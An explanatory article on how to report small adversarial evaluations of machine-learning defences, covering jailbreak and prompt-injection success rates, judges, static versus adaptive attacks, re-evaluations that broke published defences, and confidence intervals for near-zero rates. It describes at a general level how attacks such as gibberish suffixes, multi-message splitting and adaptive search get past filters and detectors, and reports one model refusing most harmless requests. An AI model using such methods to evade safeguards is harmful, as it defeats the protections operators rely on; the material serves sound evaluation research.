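# Reporting results from small adversarial evaluations of machine learning defences

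## What is a small evaluation of a defence, and what can it claim?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how attackers can deliberately make machine learning systems fail, and how developers can prevent it. A *defence* is a change to a model, or to the system around it, meant to make such attacks fail. Researchers who propose a defence often test it on a small scale. They attack the protected system with about a hundred test cases, count the successful attacks, and compare that number with the result for the unprotected system.

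### One filter, 100 requests

Suppose a developer has trained a chat model, a language model that answers questions in conversation, to refuse harmful requests. The developer adds a filter that reads each prompt and blocks suspicious ones. A tester then collects 100 harmful requests, such as one for a phishing email, and tries to get the model to answer each. Any procedure for getting an answer is an *attack*, usually called a "jailbreak" when the target is a chat model. Some attacks set the request inside a story or translate it into a rarely used language. Others append a string of characters that a search algorithm has found to weaken refusals.

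*JailbreakBench* (Chao, Debenedetti and colleagues, 2024) ran almost exactly this test. It collected 100 harmful requests in ten categories, ran four attacks on four chat models, and then tried the resulting prompts again with defences in place. One defence was a perplexity filter, which rejects prompts whose text is too improbable according to a language model. For two of the attacks, the table shows how many of the 100 requests succeeded without and with this filter. GCG (greedy coordinate gradient) builds a suffix that usually looks like gibberish. "Template plus search" combines a handwritten prompt with a suffix found by random search.

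| Model | GCG, no filter | GCG, filter | Template plus search, no filter | Template plus search, filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna | 80 | 3 | 89 | 88 |
| Llama-2 | 3 | 1 | 90 | 73 |
| GPT-3.5 | 47 | 0 | 93 | 61 |
| GPT-4 | 4 | 0 | 78 | 70 |

These models are old and the rates are no guide to current systems, but the fall from 90 to 73 on Llama-2 is a good worked example.

A reader needs the *threat model*, a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, to understand what the 73 means. The taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) also uses goals, knowledge and capabilities. In JailbreakBench, the attacker wants an answer to the harmful request and may send any text, but may not edit the system prompt, which holds the operator's standing instructions, or write the opening words of the model's reply. The attacker's knowledge varies with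 the attack. GCG needs the model's internal parameters, while some other attacks need only its replies.

An evaluation also needs a *judge*, a person or program that decides whether a reply counts as a success. Chao and colleagues compared six automatic judges with human labels on 300 prompts and replies. A rule that looks for stock refusal phrases matched the human labels 56.0% of the time, while the language model Llama-3-70B, given a suitable prompt, matched them 90.7% of the time. They adopted Llama-3-70B, so the 73 is a count of that model's verdicts, some of which are wrong.

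The *attack success rate* is the share of attack goals that the judge counts as met, under a stated number of attempts per goal. For *n* goals and at most *K* attempts at each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} s_i ,$$

where $s_i$ is 1 if at least one attempt at goal *i* succeeds and 0 otherwise. The name misleads people, as Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out: the denominator is normally the number of goals, not the number of attacks. An attacker who fails 24 times on a request and succeeds on the 25th scores one success out of one. Nor does everyone use the same denominator. *Breaking the Assumptions* (2026), an audit of jailbreak defences, divides jailbroken conversations by all conversations. Two papers that both report 30% may therefore have measured different things.

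### Robust accuracy, and static and adaptive attacks

Research on image classifiers, which came before research on chat models, usually reports the defence's successes rather than the attacker's. The attacker makes small changes to a picture so that the classifier mislabels it, and *robust accuracy* is the share of inputs that the classifier still labels correctly under attack. Suppose a classifier labels 940 of 1,000 photographs correctly, and an attack that may shift each pixel by a small fixed amount makes it mislabel 430 of those 940. Robust accuracy is then 510 out of 1,000, or 51%. If the tester counts only photographs that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack, the attack success rate is 430 out of 940, or about 46%. The two percentages don't add up to 100% because the 60 photographs that the classifier mislabelled without an attack count against robust accuracy but are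 left out of the attack success rate.

Both measures depend on how strong the attack is. If the attack is weak, the measured robust accuracy is too high and the attack success rate is too low, so the defence looks better than it is.

This is why the difference between static and adaptive attacks matters. A *static attack* is fixed before the tester knows the defence, such as a published list of prompts. An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defence. The filtered columns of the table come from static attacks. Chao and colleagues re-used the strings that each attack had found on the unprotected model, and they note that this gives only a lower bound on the worst-case success rate. The GCG column shows how much stronger a defence can look under a static attack than it is. On Vicuna the filter cut GCG's successes from 80 to 3, as one would expect, because GCG's suffixes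 were gibberish and the filter rejects improbable text. An adaptive attacker would restrict the search to suffixes that read like ordinary sentences.

The gap between static and adaptive attacks varies in size. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compares the two on defences against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that a model reads while working for someone else. Its static attacks are fixed templates from a benchmark, while its adaptive attacks revise the hidden text based on what happens. With the strongest attack of each kind, the success rate on Qwen3-4B, averaged over defences, was 21.7% for static attacks and 41.8% for adaptive ones, a gap of 20.1 percentage points. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct the gap was 11.5 points. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) argue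 that an evaluation is convincing only if it uses strong adaptive attacks, because these have regularly broken defences after publication.

### What "small" covers

An evaluation can be small in its number of prompts, models or random seeds, or in its attack budget, and it can be large in one of these but small in another. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) tested eight attacks, a fair number, but they used 50 requests and three models, and cut each attack to fit the available computing power.

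Using only a few prompts limits what can be concluded about other requests. With 100 prompts, a single request changes the rate by one percentage point, and a claim about one of ten categories rests on about ten cases. A confidence interval can quantify this uncertainty only if the prompts resemble a random sample of some larger set of requests. The 100 requests in JailbreakBench are a curated set, not a random sample of what malicious users type. Of these, 45 come from earlier collections and 55 are new.

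Testing a defence on only a few models limits the claim that it works in general. The last two columns of the table show the same filter facing the same attack on four models, and the attack's successes fall by 1, 17, 32 and 8. A researcher who tested only GPT-3.5 would have reported that the filter was useful, while one who tested only Vicuna would have reported that it was useless. Testing more prompts on the same model would not have shown either researcher that the result depends on the model.

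A *random seed* is the number that fixes the random choices in a training run, an attack or a sampled answer. Seeds matter most when the defence retrains the model, because two training runs with different seeds produce two different models, and one may resist attack better than the other. A study with one training run can establish a good deal about the resulting model while leaving open whether the training method or chance produced the result. A ready-made filter with a fixed threshold needs no training, so chance enters only through the attack's search and the model's answers. Chao and colleagues removed the randomness in the answers by having each model always choose its most likely next word. They measured their rates under that setting, which may differ from the one an ordinary user faces.

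A limited attack budget restricts what a study can say about a persistent attacker. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 with no jailbreak at all. With one reply per request, none of their three judges counted a single success. They then asked for 100 replies to each unchanged request, at a common setting that lets answers vary, and a language-model judge counted at least one success on half of the requests. (A judge that only looks for refusal phrases counted all 50, and some of the replies were incoherent or off the subject.) The arithmetic behind this is simple. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *K* attempts is

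$$1-(1-p)^K .$$

With *p* at 1% and 90 attempts, this comes to about 60%. The formula is only an illustration, because real attempts are rarely independent and requests differ in difficulty. It still shows that a low success rate at one attempt per request is weak evidence of how the defence would perform against someone who can keep asking.

Changing the attacks' budgets can also reverse a comparison between them. On Vicuna, an attack that rewrites the request beat one that wraps it in nested fiction by 32 points when the rewriting attack could collect up to 25 replies and the fiction attack only one. When Nguyen and colleagues limited each attack to five replies, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. They also had the rewriting attack run fewer separate searches, so the reply limit may not explain the whole change.

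### Three kinds of claim

Chouldechova and colleagues use a medical example to separate three things that a researcher may mean by a difference in success rates. In a trial, 65% of patients on a new treatment are alive after three years, against 40% of those on the standard one. The *descriptive* claim is that the survival rate is higher for the trial patients on the new treatment. The *inferential* claim is that the new treatment raises three-year survival among similar patients, including those outside the trial. The *evaluative* claim is that the new treatment is better. This requires both the inferential claim and an argument that three-year survival is the right measure, whatever the side effects and the cost.

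Here is one sentence of each kind about the perplexity filter:

- Descriptive: "When we re-used prompts found on the unfiltered model, our judge counted successes on 73 of 100 requests to Llama-2 with the filter, and on 90 without it."
- Inferential: "For harmful requests like these 100, the filter lowers the probability that this attack succeeds against Llama-2."
- Evaluative: "Llama-2 is safer with the filter than without it."

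The descriptive sentence needs correct counting and a full account of the set-up. Even a very small study can support it.

The inferential sentence has to refer to a population. Statisticians use the word *estimand* for the quantity in that population that a measured rate is supposed to estimate. Chouldechova and colleagues define it for jailbreaks by specifying three parts of the threat model: the distribution of harmful requests, the criteria that make a reply a true success, and the conditions under which the attacker works. The estimand is then the probability of a true success on a request from that distribution under those conditions. If a paper leaves any of these unstated, readers can't tell what the 73% estimates. The same distinction applies to ordinary benchmarks. According to Executive Gov, a trade news site, NIST separates "benchmark accuracy", performance on a fixed set of questions,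 from "generalized accuracy", performance over a broader population of similar questions.

The evaluative sentence can be false even if the inferential one is true. The attacker in the example did not know about the filter, but a real attacker might. Success rates also leave out what a defence does to harmless use. Chao and colleagues paired their harmful requests with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rephrasing the request, succeeded on 69 harmful requests against Vicuna and on none against Llama-2. Llama-2 looks far safer by that measure, but it also refused more than 60% of the harmless requests, while Vicuna refused 9%. More test prompts would not settle which model is better, because that depends on what one wants from it.

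Chouldechova and colleagues go further and hold that anyone who compares success rates to show which system is safer is already making inferential and evaluative claims, even if they don't say so. This seems right for papers that propose a defence, since people build defences to work on prompts beyond the ones they tested. A paper can stay descriptive, but doing so takes discipline. Nguyen and colleagues state that they report the rates they observed and do not claim statistical significance for the differences. Yet in their abstract they interpret the repeated-request result as "suggesting probabilistic suppression rather than robust exclusion" of unsafe behaviour, which is a hedged remark about how refusal works, based on one model and 50 requests.

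How far a small study's results generalise depends on the size of the effect and on what they are generalised to. The fall from 80 to 3 for GCG on Vicuna is so large that another 100 requests of the same kind would be very unlikely to reverse it. The fall from 89 to 88 for the other attack is a difference of one request. Neither result shows how the filter would perform against an attacker who has read about it.

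### Reproduction and replication

Someone else can test whether a claim holds beyond the original runs. *Reproduction* means rerunning a study with its original code and data. *Replication* means testing the study's claim again with newly collected data or a new implementation. To reproduce the Llama-2 result, a team would send the published prompts through the same filter to the same model, score the responses with the same judge, and look for 73 successes. To replicate it, a team might write 100 new requests, or rebuild the filter from its description, and see whether the success rate still falls.

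These definitions stay close to the US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019), which defines reproducibility as consistent results from the same data, code and conditions of analysis, and replicability as consistent results across studies that each obtained their own data. It adds a third term, generalizability, for results that also hold in other contexts or populations. Testing the filter on a model outside the original four would be a test of generalizability.

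Other authors use the two words the opposite way round, so readers have to be careful. *Terminologies for Reproducible Research* (Barba, 2018) traces "reproducible research" to geophysicists who in the early 1990s wanted colleagues to be able to regenerate every figure with a single command. Barba finds the first outright swap in a 2009 workshop paper at a machine learning conference, whose author gave almost no reason for it. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a large computer science publisher, then used the swapped meanings in the badges it puts on papers. Under the old rules, which survive in ACM's *Artifact Review and Badging* (2020), "Results Replicated" meant that another team had obtained the main results partly with the authors' own materials, and "Results Reproduced" meant that it had done so without them.

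ACM's *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020) swapped the meanings of "reproduced" and "replicated" for badges issued from 15 May 2020, to match wider scientific usage. ACM did not alter documents that already carried a badge, so a 2018 paper may still be labelled "Results Replicated" when someone only reran the authors' code.

Some cases are still hard to classify. Suppose a team rebuilds the filter from scratch but tests it on the same 100 requests. That is a replication if a new implementation is enough, but not under the National Academies' definition, which requires new data, or ACM's, which requires materials that the second team developed "completely independently". Other definitions are still in use. *A scoping review on metrics to quantify reproducibility*, from 2025, uses "reproducibility" for the extent to which a study's results agree with those of its replications. Barba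 saw no remedy other than authors defining the words each time they use them.

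## What does a failed attack show, and what does a successful one show?

Rerunning the test of the perplexity filter on Llama-2 can confirm the count of 73 successes, but it shows nothing about attacks that nobody has tried. A claim that a defence is robust covers every attack the threat model allows, including the untried ones. An attacker therefore needs only one working attack to show that a defence can fail, whereas a defender has to show that no attack can work, as Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) point out in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*.

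If a developer claims that no phishing request gets past a filter, one that does disproves the claim, provided the attacker kept to the threat model. Fifty failed attempts don't prove the claim, because the attackers may have chosen the wrong method, stopped too early or made a mistake. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, write that attacks very often fail because of a correctable error in how the tester ran them.

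Testing more ordinary inputs doesn't rule out a successful attack. Carlini and colleagues imagine a system that fails on one random input in a billion. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing a failure. An attacker can search for a failing input instead of picking inputs at random, and may find one.

### Why measured robustness is an upper bound

The argument is easiest to state for image classifiers. Take *n* photographs $x_i$ with correct labels $y_i$, and let $B(x_i)$ be all the altered versions of a photograph that the threat model allows. Let $c(x', y_i)$ be 1 if the classifier labels the altered picture $x'$ correctly and 0 if it does not. The true worst-case robust accuracy is

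$$R^{*} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{x' \in B(x_i)} c(x', y_i).$$

A photograph counts towards $R^{*}$ only if the classifier gets every allowed version right. There are far too many versions to check, so testers run a limited set of attacks *A*, each of which turns $x_i$ into one allowed picture $a(x_i)$. They measure

$$R_A = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{a \in A} c(a(x_i), y_i)\ \geq\ R^{*}.$$

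The inequality holds because the attacks try only some of the allowed versions of each photograph. Every photograph they break also counts against $R^{*}$, but they may miss a version of a surviving photograph that would fool the model. Adding an attack can only lower $R_A$ or leave it unchanged. The measured attack success rate, by contrast, is a lower bound on the rate that the best possible attacker would achieve.

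The formula takes the minimum separately for each photograph. Suppose two attacks each fool a classifier on 40 of 100 photographs, with no overlap. Each attack alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but an attacker who can use both reduces it to 20%.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, show how much measured accuracy under attack can overstate the true figure. They attacked a group of image classifiers whose developers had trained them to give diverse answers, hoping that no single altered picture would fool the whole group. The developers had reported 48.4% accuracy under attack. Tramèr and colleagues left the defence unchanged and strengthened the attack step by step.

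| Change to the attack (each added to those above) | Measured robust accuracy |
|---|---|
| Developers' settings, 10 steps of search | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| Three runs on each picture | 7% |
| A different kind of attack on the pictures that remained | 5% |
| A few repeats of that attack | 0% |

Using more than 250 steps made no further difference. A tester who stopped there could have correctly said that the attack had converged, but would have reported a robust accuracy of 10% when the defence's true figure on these pictures was zero.

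Unlike an attack, a correct mathematical proof gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, meaning that the accuracy cannot fall below the proven level. Carlini and colleagues add that such proofs generally cover only a specific set of inputs, so robustness on other inputs remains unproven.

### When a successful attack counts

A successful attack refutes a claim only if it stays within the claim's threat model. If a defence paper claims robustness to changes up to a certain size by one measure, an attack that makes a different kind of change is a useful finding, but it "is not a break of the defense", as Carlini and colleagues put it. If the paper gives no threat model, readers can't tell which attacks would count against the defence.

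The success must also be real. A judge may count a harmless reply from a language model as a success, in which case the measured attack success rate is no longer a safe lower bound. Nasr and colleagues checked all their attacks by hand for this reason. One of their automated attackers had earned a high score by repeating a string many times, which was not useful evidence about the defence.

Randomised defences raise a similar problem because they make random choices and so will sometimes fail by chance. Tramèr and colleagues found one classifier that mislabelled 5% to 10% of unaltered pictures on any given try, so an attacker could resubmit the same picture until the classifier got it wrong. When Athalye and colleagues attacked two randomised defences, they guarded against lucky hits by counting only pictures that fooled the classifier ten times out of ten. Accuracy still fell below 10% for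 one defence and to zero for the other.

How much a valid attack refutes depends on what the developer claimed. A single success refutes the claim that no attack works. To refute a claim of 57% robust accuracy, an attack has to push accuracy below 57%, and the size of the drop matters. Tramèr and colleagues attacked a defence that blends each picture with others, and cut its accuracy from about 57% to 43.9%. The same classifier had scored 42.5% without the blending, so the attack removed nearly all of the claimed benefit. The 57% was an accurate record of performance against the weaker attack, but it was a mistake to read it as the classifier's robustness.

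### Three rounds of re-evaluation

Three groups of researchers have attacked published defences again with more effort. The two earlier studies cover image classifiers and are now dated, but they explain why the field distrusts failed attacks as evidence that a defence works.

Athalye and colleagues tested nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) that claimed robustness against an attacker with full access to the model. They excluded two other defences with mathematical proofs and one that claimed robustness only against attackers without such access. They attacked each of the nine under the threat model of its own paper. Six failed completely and one partly. Accuracy fell to 0% for four of these seven, and to 5%, 9% and 55% for the other three.

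The usual attacks on image classifiers follow the gradient, which shows how to change each pixel to increase the classifier's error. All seven defences made the gradient useless, so these attacks failed, but images that fooled the classifier still existed, and other methods could find them. For one defence, PixelDefend, accuracy under attack fell from a claimed 46% to 9%.

Athalye and colleagues could not refute the claims of the two remaining papers. Both papers used adversarial training, which means training the classifier on attacked pictures. One classifier kept 47% accuracy when the attacker could shift each pixel by about 3% of its range, and the other kept 15% when the limit was half as large. These figures are modest, and neither paper claimed more than its attacks supported.

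According to Tramèr and colleagues, almost no defence papers tried an adaptive attack in 2017, a third did in 2018, and nearly all did by 2020. They selected thirteen defences from three leading machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, and weakened or broke every one. One defence's robust accuracy fell from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%, and another's fell from a claimed 57% to below 5%. Others lost less, including one that fell from 55% to 37%. The developers of twelve of the defences acknowledged that the attacks worked, and those of the thirteenth did not reply.

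This result is more worrying for a small laboratory than the one from 2018. Most of these developers had designed an attack against their own defence and concluded from its failure that the defence held. Tramèr and colleagues proved them wrong using existing techniques. A failed adaptive attack is better evidence that a defence works than a failed static one, but it is still weak.

In October 2025, Nasr and colleagues tested twelve defences meant to protect language models from jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero. The new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

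| How the defence works | Success rate of the automated attack |
|---|---|
| Adds instructions to the prompt | Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching above 95%, RPO 98% |
| Trains the model on known attacks | Circuit Breakers 100%, StruQ 100%, MetaSecAlign 96% |
| Screens text with a separate detector | PromptGuard 94%, Protect AI 90%, Model Armor 90%, PIGuard 71% |
| Relies on a check that the attacker is assumed not to know | MELON 95%, Data Sentinel above 80% |

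The fixed attacks in AgentDojo, a prompt-injection benchmark in which a model handles email, calendars and similar tools, succeeded against MetaSecAlign 2% of the time. The figure for MELON assumes an attacker who knows how the defence works, but the attack succeeded 76% of the time even without that knowledge.

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public contest with more than 500 participants. In 29 scenarios attacked by both the participants and the automated search, the search succeeded in 69%, while at least one participant succeeded in every scenario. A laboratory using only the automated attack would therefore have recorded the defended system as holding in about nine scenarios where a human attack succeeded. The comparison slightly favours the humans, because the automated attack had one run per scenario and up to several hundred people tried each one. The best single participant among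 those who tried all 29 succeeded in 75%.

### What these studies leave open

The studies' combined counts, in which about nine defences in ten fail, can't establish a general failure rate, because nobody chose the defences at random. The 2018 study comes closest to a full count, but it covers only one kind of defence at one conference in one year. Tramèr and colleagues looked for papers that illustrated an idea clearly, and where two seemed likely to fail in the same way, they took only one. They did report every defence they had initially selected, so they did not omit any that survived.

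Nasr and colleagues chose twelve defences to cover a range of techniques, but they left out "plan-then-execute" systems, in which the model decides which tools to use before it reads any untrusted text. Instructions hidden in that text come too late to change the plan, so the attack would have been certain to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. These systems suit only some tasks, and Nasr and colleagues say that they noticeably reduce usefulness. Including them would have lowered the share of broken defences, but the other defences would have been just as vulnerable.

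Readers can't use the figures in the table to rank the defences either. Nasr and colleagues followed each original paper's test procedure as far as they could, so the benchmarks and the definition of success differ from row to row. For Data Sentinel, for example, the figure is the hijacked model's accuracy on the attacker's task. Nasr and colleagues say that the numbers are not necessarily comparable.

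Breaking a defence does not prove that its central idea is worthless, and Tramèr and colleagues expressly avoid that conclusion. In one case they removed a defence's preprocessing step and attacked the classifier alone. It was still somewhat robust, and they could not push its accuracy below 10%. Training on damaged and reconstructed images seems to have helped somewhat, though much less than the paper had claimed.

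### Is an all-powerful attacker too strict a standard?

Carlini and colleagues ask testers to assume an "infinitely thorough" adversary who will take as long as the attack needs. Nasr and colleagues assume an adversary with large computing resources, because they want to know whether a defence works at all, not how hard it is to break. A small laboratory may reasonably object that neither it nor any real attacker has infinite time, and that it could never publish anything under this standard.

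The objection is weaker than it looks, because many of the successful attacks needed few resources. Making the steps three times as large, which took the diverse classifiers from 48% to 26%, requires no extra computing. In the AgentDojo experiments, the median number of queries before the first success ranged from 13 to 110 across all combinations of model and defence, excluding scenarios where the search failed. Developers can also misjudge what is infeasible. One defence tested in 2018 randomly resized and padded each picture, and its paper described a stronger attack as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues found a way to attack the full range of random choices, and accuracy fell from 32.8% to zero.

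The objection still has some force. The contest offered $20,000 in prizes, and one of the automated methods kept retraining a language model as it attacked. Even expert attackers have to stop at some point. Tramèr and colleagues did not evaluate one version of a defence because training it would have taken around ten years of processor time. They were confident that they had pushed another defence about as far as it would go, but they admit that this confidence is "ultimately always" empirical. It rests on the defence's simplicity and on the fact that doubling the search and restarting it ten times changed accuracy by only one percentage point.

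So a small laboratory should name the attacks and budget it used and claim no more than they support. Reporting a budget differs from writing a limit on computing power into the threat model. "We tried 500 queries per request and none succeeded" describes what the tester did, whereas "The system is secure against anyone limited to 500 queries" is a claim about every such attacker, including cleverer ones, and needs far more evidence. Athalye and colleagues call artificial limits on the attacker's computing power meaningless. A limit seems defensible if something outside the evaluation enforces it, such as a service that closes an account after a fixed number of refused requests, though the developer would then have to consider attackers who open several accounts.

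Reporting the attack budget doesn't excuse a weak attack. Nasr and colleagues advise academic researchers to spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, since they are often best placed to see its weak points. This takes a few days and doesn't require a computing cluster.

### "Robust", "robust to the attacks tested" and "raises the attacker's cost"

Papers often slide between these three phrases, which need different evidence.

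| Wording | What it covers | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| "Robust" | Every attack within the threat model | A proof or an argument from the system's design; failed adaptive attacks give only provisional support |
| "Robust to the attacks tested" | The named attacks at the stated budget | Results for each attack, and proof that the same attacks work on the unprotected system |
| "Raises the attacker's cost" | The effort that an attacker who knows the defence must spend | The same measure of effort with and without the defence, with failed runs included |

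A small study can rarely justify calling a defence "robust" without qualification. The plan-then-execute systems can justify the word for a limited set of tasks, because the argument rests on what hidden text can influence and not on how many attacks have failed. Without a proof or an argument of that kind, an evaluation can at most "fail to prove that the defense is broken", as Nasr and colleagues put it. A number and a threat model make the claim easier to check. Athalye and colleagues suggest a sentence that gives the accuracy, the largest change allowed to each pixel and the attacker's level of access. Breaking the defence within those limits would then refute the claim.

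A failed attack is evidence about a defence only if the same attack works when the defence is switched off. Without any added defence, the standard fixed attack in AgentDojo succeeded in 0% of scenarios against GPT-5 Mini, while the adaptive search succeeded in 75%. A developer who added a useless filter to that model and ran only the fixed attack would see no attacks succeed. They could then make the natural claim for a small study, that the defence is "robust to the attacks tested", even though the filter did nothing.

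The phrase is also easy to misread, because readers remember "robust" longer than its qualifier. It is safer to omit the word, give the result as the descriptive sentence about the perplexity filter does, and then state what was not tested: "We did not test an attacker who knows about the filter."

Claims that a defence makes attacks harder are attractive because a defence that can be broken may still be worth having. Nasr and colleagues accept that detectors have practical value against unsophisticated attackers. In their data, the median number of queries before a first success rose from 14 for Llama-3.3 70B to 37 for MetaSecAlign, a version of the same model with extra training against prompt injection. The search still succeeded against MetaSecAlign in 96% of scenarios. Attackers therefore needed roughly two to three times as many queries, which may matter if each query risks discovery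 and hardly matters if queries are easy to make.

Such medians leave out every scenario in which the search found no successful attack within 800 queries. With the PIGuard detector in front of Llama-3.3 70B, the median was 45 queries but the search succeeded in only 61% of scenarios, so 45 understates how many queries an attack typically takes. A developer also has to consider how the defence affects users. In the same experiments, PIGuard reduced the share of ordinary tasks that the model completed from 57% to 31%.

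Small differences in success rate can also be hard to interpret. On GPT-5 Mini, the prompting defence Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. This is hard to reconcile with Nasr and colleagues' statement that prompting defences offer no improvement over an unprotected model. They report that results vary a lot between runs of the search, and they expect a larger budget to break GPT-5 Mini too, but they did not test a larger budget. Until someone does, the fall to 47% is evidence only about this search at this budget, and it leaves open whether Spotlighting makes a more persistent attacker work harder.

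How much a defence slows an attacker depends on what the attacker knows. Contest participants, who did not know which defences were in place, attacked one AgentDojo scenario with and without MELON. On Gemini 2.5 Pro in its reasoning mode, 11.1% of their submissions succeeded without MELON and 0.4% with it. The automated search, run over many scenarios with knowledge of how MELON works, needed a median of 13 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro without MELON and 20 with it. The two experiments differ in too many ways for an exact comparison, but a developer who had only the contest result would probably have overestimated how much MELON slows an attacker who knows how it works.

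## How much can a few hundred test cases establish?

Most of the papers that Nasr and colleagues re-tested had reported attack success rates near zero. Such rates often come from weak attacks, which statistical analysis can't correct for. But even a strong attack that fails on every prompt in a short list could have a true success rate well above zero, and a short calculation gives how high that rate could be.

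### No successes in 50 attempts

Suppose a tester sends 50 harmful requests to a protected model and gets no harmful answer. Suppose also that the 50 are a random sample from a population of requests on which the attack succeeds at some true rate *p*. The chance of 50 failures in a row is $(1-p)^{50}$. With *p* at 10% this chance is about 0.5%, so a true rate of 10% is hard to reconcile with the result. With *p* at 2% it is 36%, so a true rate of 2% remains quite plausible. The one-sided 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean run would have a chance of exactly 5%:

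$$(1-p)^{50}=0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1-0.05^{1/50}\approx 5.8\% .$$

The "95%" describes the method, which over many studies of this kind gives a bound above the true rate at least 95% of the time.

The *rule of three* is a shortcut that replaces the exact bound with 3/*n*, which here is 3/50, or 6%. It works because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits the rule to a 1983 medical paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand, "If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?"

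The bound falls slowly as the number of test cases grows. If no attack succeeds in 100 trials, the bound is 3.0%. A tester needs 299 trials without a success to get below 1%, and about 3,000 to get below 0.1%. AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests, would give 0.57% if none of them succeeded. A single success among the original 50 trials would raise the bound from 5.8% to 9.1%.

All these figures apply only to attacks drawn from the same population as the ones tested. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, four of the six models, with no defence added, refused all 100 jailbreak prompts that came as a single message. This puts the upper bound on the attack success rate at about 3%, but only for single messages. When the attacker spread the request over four messages, the attack succeeded in 5.0%, 21.0%, 34.9% and 75.7% of conversations with the same four models, even with a monitor checking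 each conversation.

Kaur makes the general point that a model may fail on prompts that are very rare in the test but common in use. A test with no failures therefore sets no upper limit on the failure rate in use unless there is reason to think the two sets of prompts are alike. The extreme case is an adaptive attacker, who searches for prompts that make the model fail.

The bound also depends on what the tester counts as a trial. If an expert sends 100 messages, adapting each one to the model's last reply, Kaur counts them as one trial because the messages depend on each other. If all 100 fail, treating them as independent trials gives an upper bound of 3% on the attack success rate, while treating them as one trial gives a bound of 95%, which provides almost no information.

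### Intervals when some attacks succeed

Once a few attacks succeed, a tester usually wants a lower limit as well as an upper one. The textbook 95% confidence interval for a rate $\hat p$ measured on *n* prompts is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} .$$

The square root is the *standard error*, the typical distance between a measured rate and the true one. The factor 1.96 comes from the normal distribution, the bell curve that averages of many independent results tend to follow.

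The normal-approximation formula is unreliable when the measured success rate is near 0 or 1, because it uses that rate to estimate the uncertainty. With 0 successes in 50, the standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to a single point, which wrongly implies that the attack is certain never to work. With 1 success in 50, the 95% interval runs from −1.9% to 5.9%, which includes impossible negative rates. The distribution of counts in small samples is also too coarse and lopsided for a bell curve to describe well.

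In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (CLT stands for central limit theorem, the result that justifies the bell curve), Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) used simulations to test how often different kinds of interval contain the true success rate. They drew true rates evenly between 0 and 1 and generated thousands of small test results from them. With 100 questions, the textbook "95%" interval contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and smaller samples did worse. The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by repeatedly resampling the data, also did badly. It can't help if all 50 attempts in a test fail, because every resample will also contain only failures.

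Two older methods avoid these problems. The *Wilson interval* contains every true rate *p* for which the measured rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, using the standard error that *p* itself implies. For *k* successes on *n* prompts, solving that condition for *p* gives

$$\frac{k+z^2/2}{n+z^2}\ \pm\ \frac{z}{n+z^2}\sqrt{\frac{k(n-k)}{n}+\frac{z^2}{4}},\qquad z=1.96 .$$

The *Clopper-Pearson interval* uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve, the same kind of calculation as for the 50 clean trials. Its lower limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count at least as high as the one observed. Its upper limit is the true rate that would give a 2.5% chance of a count no higher than the one observed.

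| Result | Textbook interval | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 50 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 7.1% | 0% to 7.1% |
| 1 of 50 | −1.9% to 5.9% | 0.4% to 10.5% | 0.1% to 10.6% |
| 16 of 100 | 8.8% to 23.2% | 10.1% to 24.4% | 9.4% to 24.7% |
| 24 of 100 | 15.6% to 32.4% | 16.7% to 33.2% | 16.0% to 33.6% |

(The upper limit for 0 of 50 is 7.1% here and 5.8% above because a two-sided interval allows a 2.5% error at each end, while the one-sided bound puts the whole 5% at the top.)

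Clopper-Pearson guarantees at least 95% coverage, but its intervals are wider. Bowyer and colleagues recommend Wilson for a single rate, or a simple Bayesian interval that initially assumes all rates are equally likely. They decline to name a sample size above which the textbook formula becomes safe. The methods differ by only about a percentage point for rates like 24%, but the choice matters a great deal for a defence that stops nearly everything, which is what most defence papers claim.

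### From 24 successes to 16 on the same 100 prompts

A paper that proposes a defence needs an interval for the *difference* the defence makes. In an invented example, a tester runs the same 100 prompts against a model with and without a defence. The attack succeeds on 24 prompts without the defence and 16 with it, a fall of 8 percentage points.

| | Succeeds with the defence | Fails with the defence | Total |
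|---|---|---|---|
| **Succeeds without the defence** | 11 | 13 | 24 |
| **Fails without the defence** | 5 | 71 | 76 |
| **Total** | 16 | 84 | 100 |

The defence stopped 13 attacks and let in 5 that had failed before. New successes like these are common in practice. A defence may rewrite the prompt in a way that helps the attacker, or the model's answer may vary from one run to the next. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, single-message attacks succeeded more often with the defence than without it in 11 of 30 combinations of model and defence.

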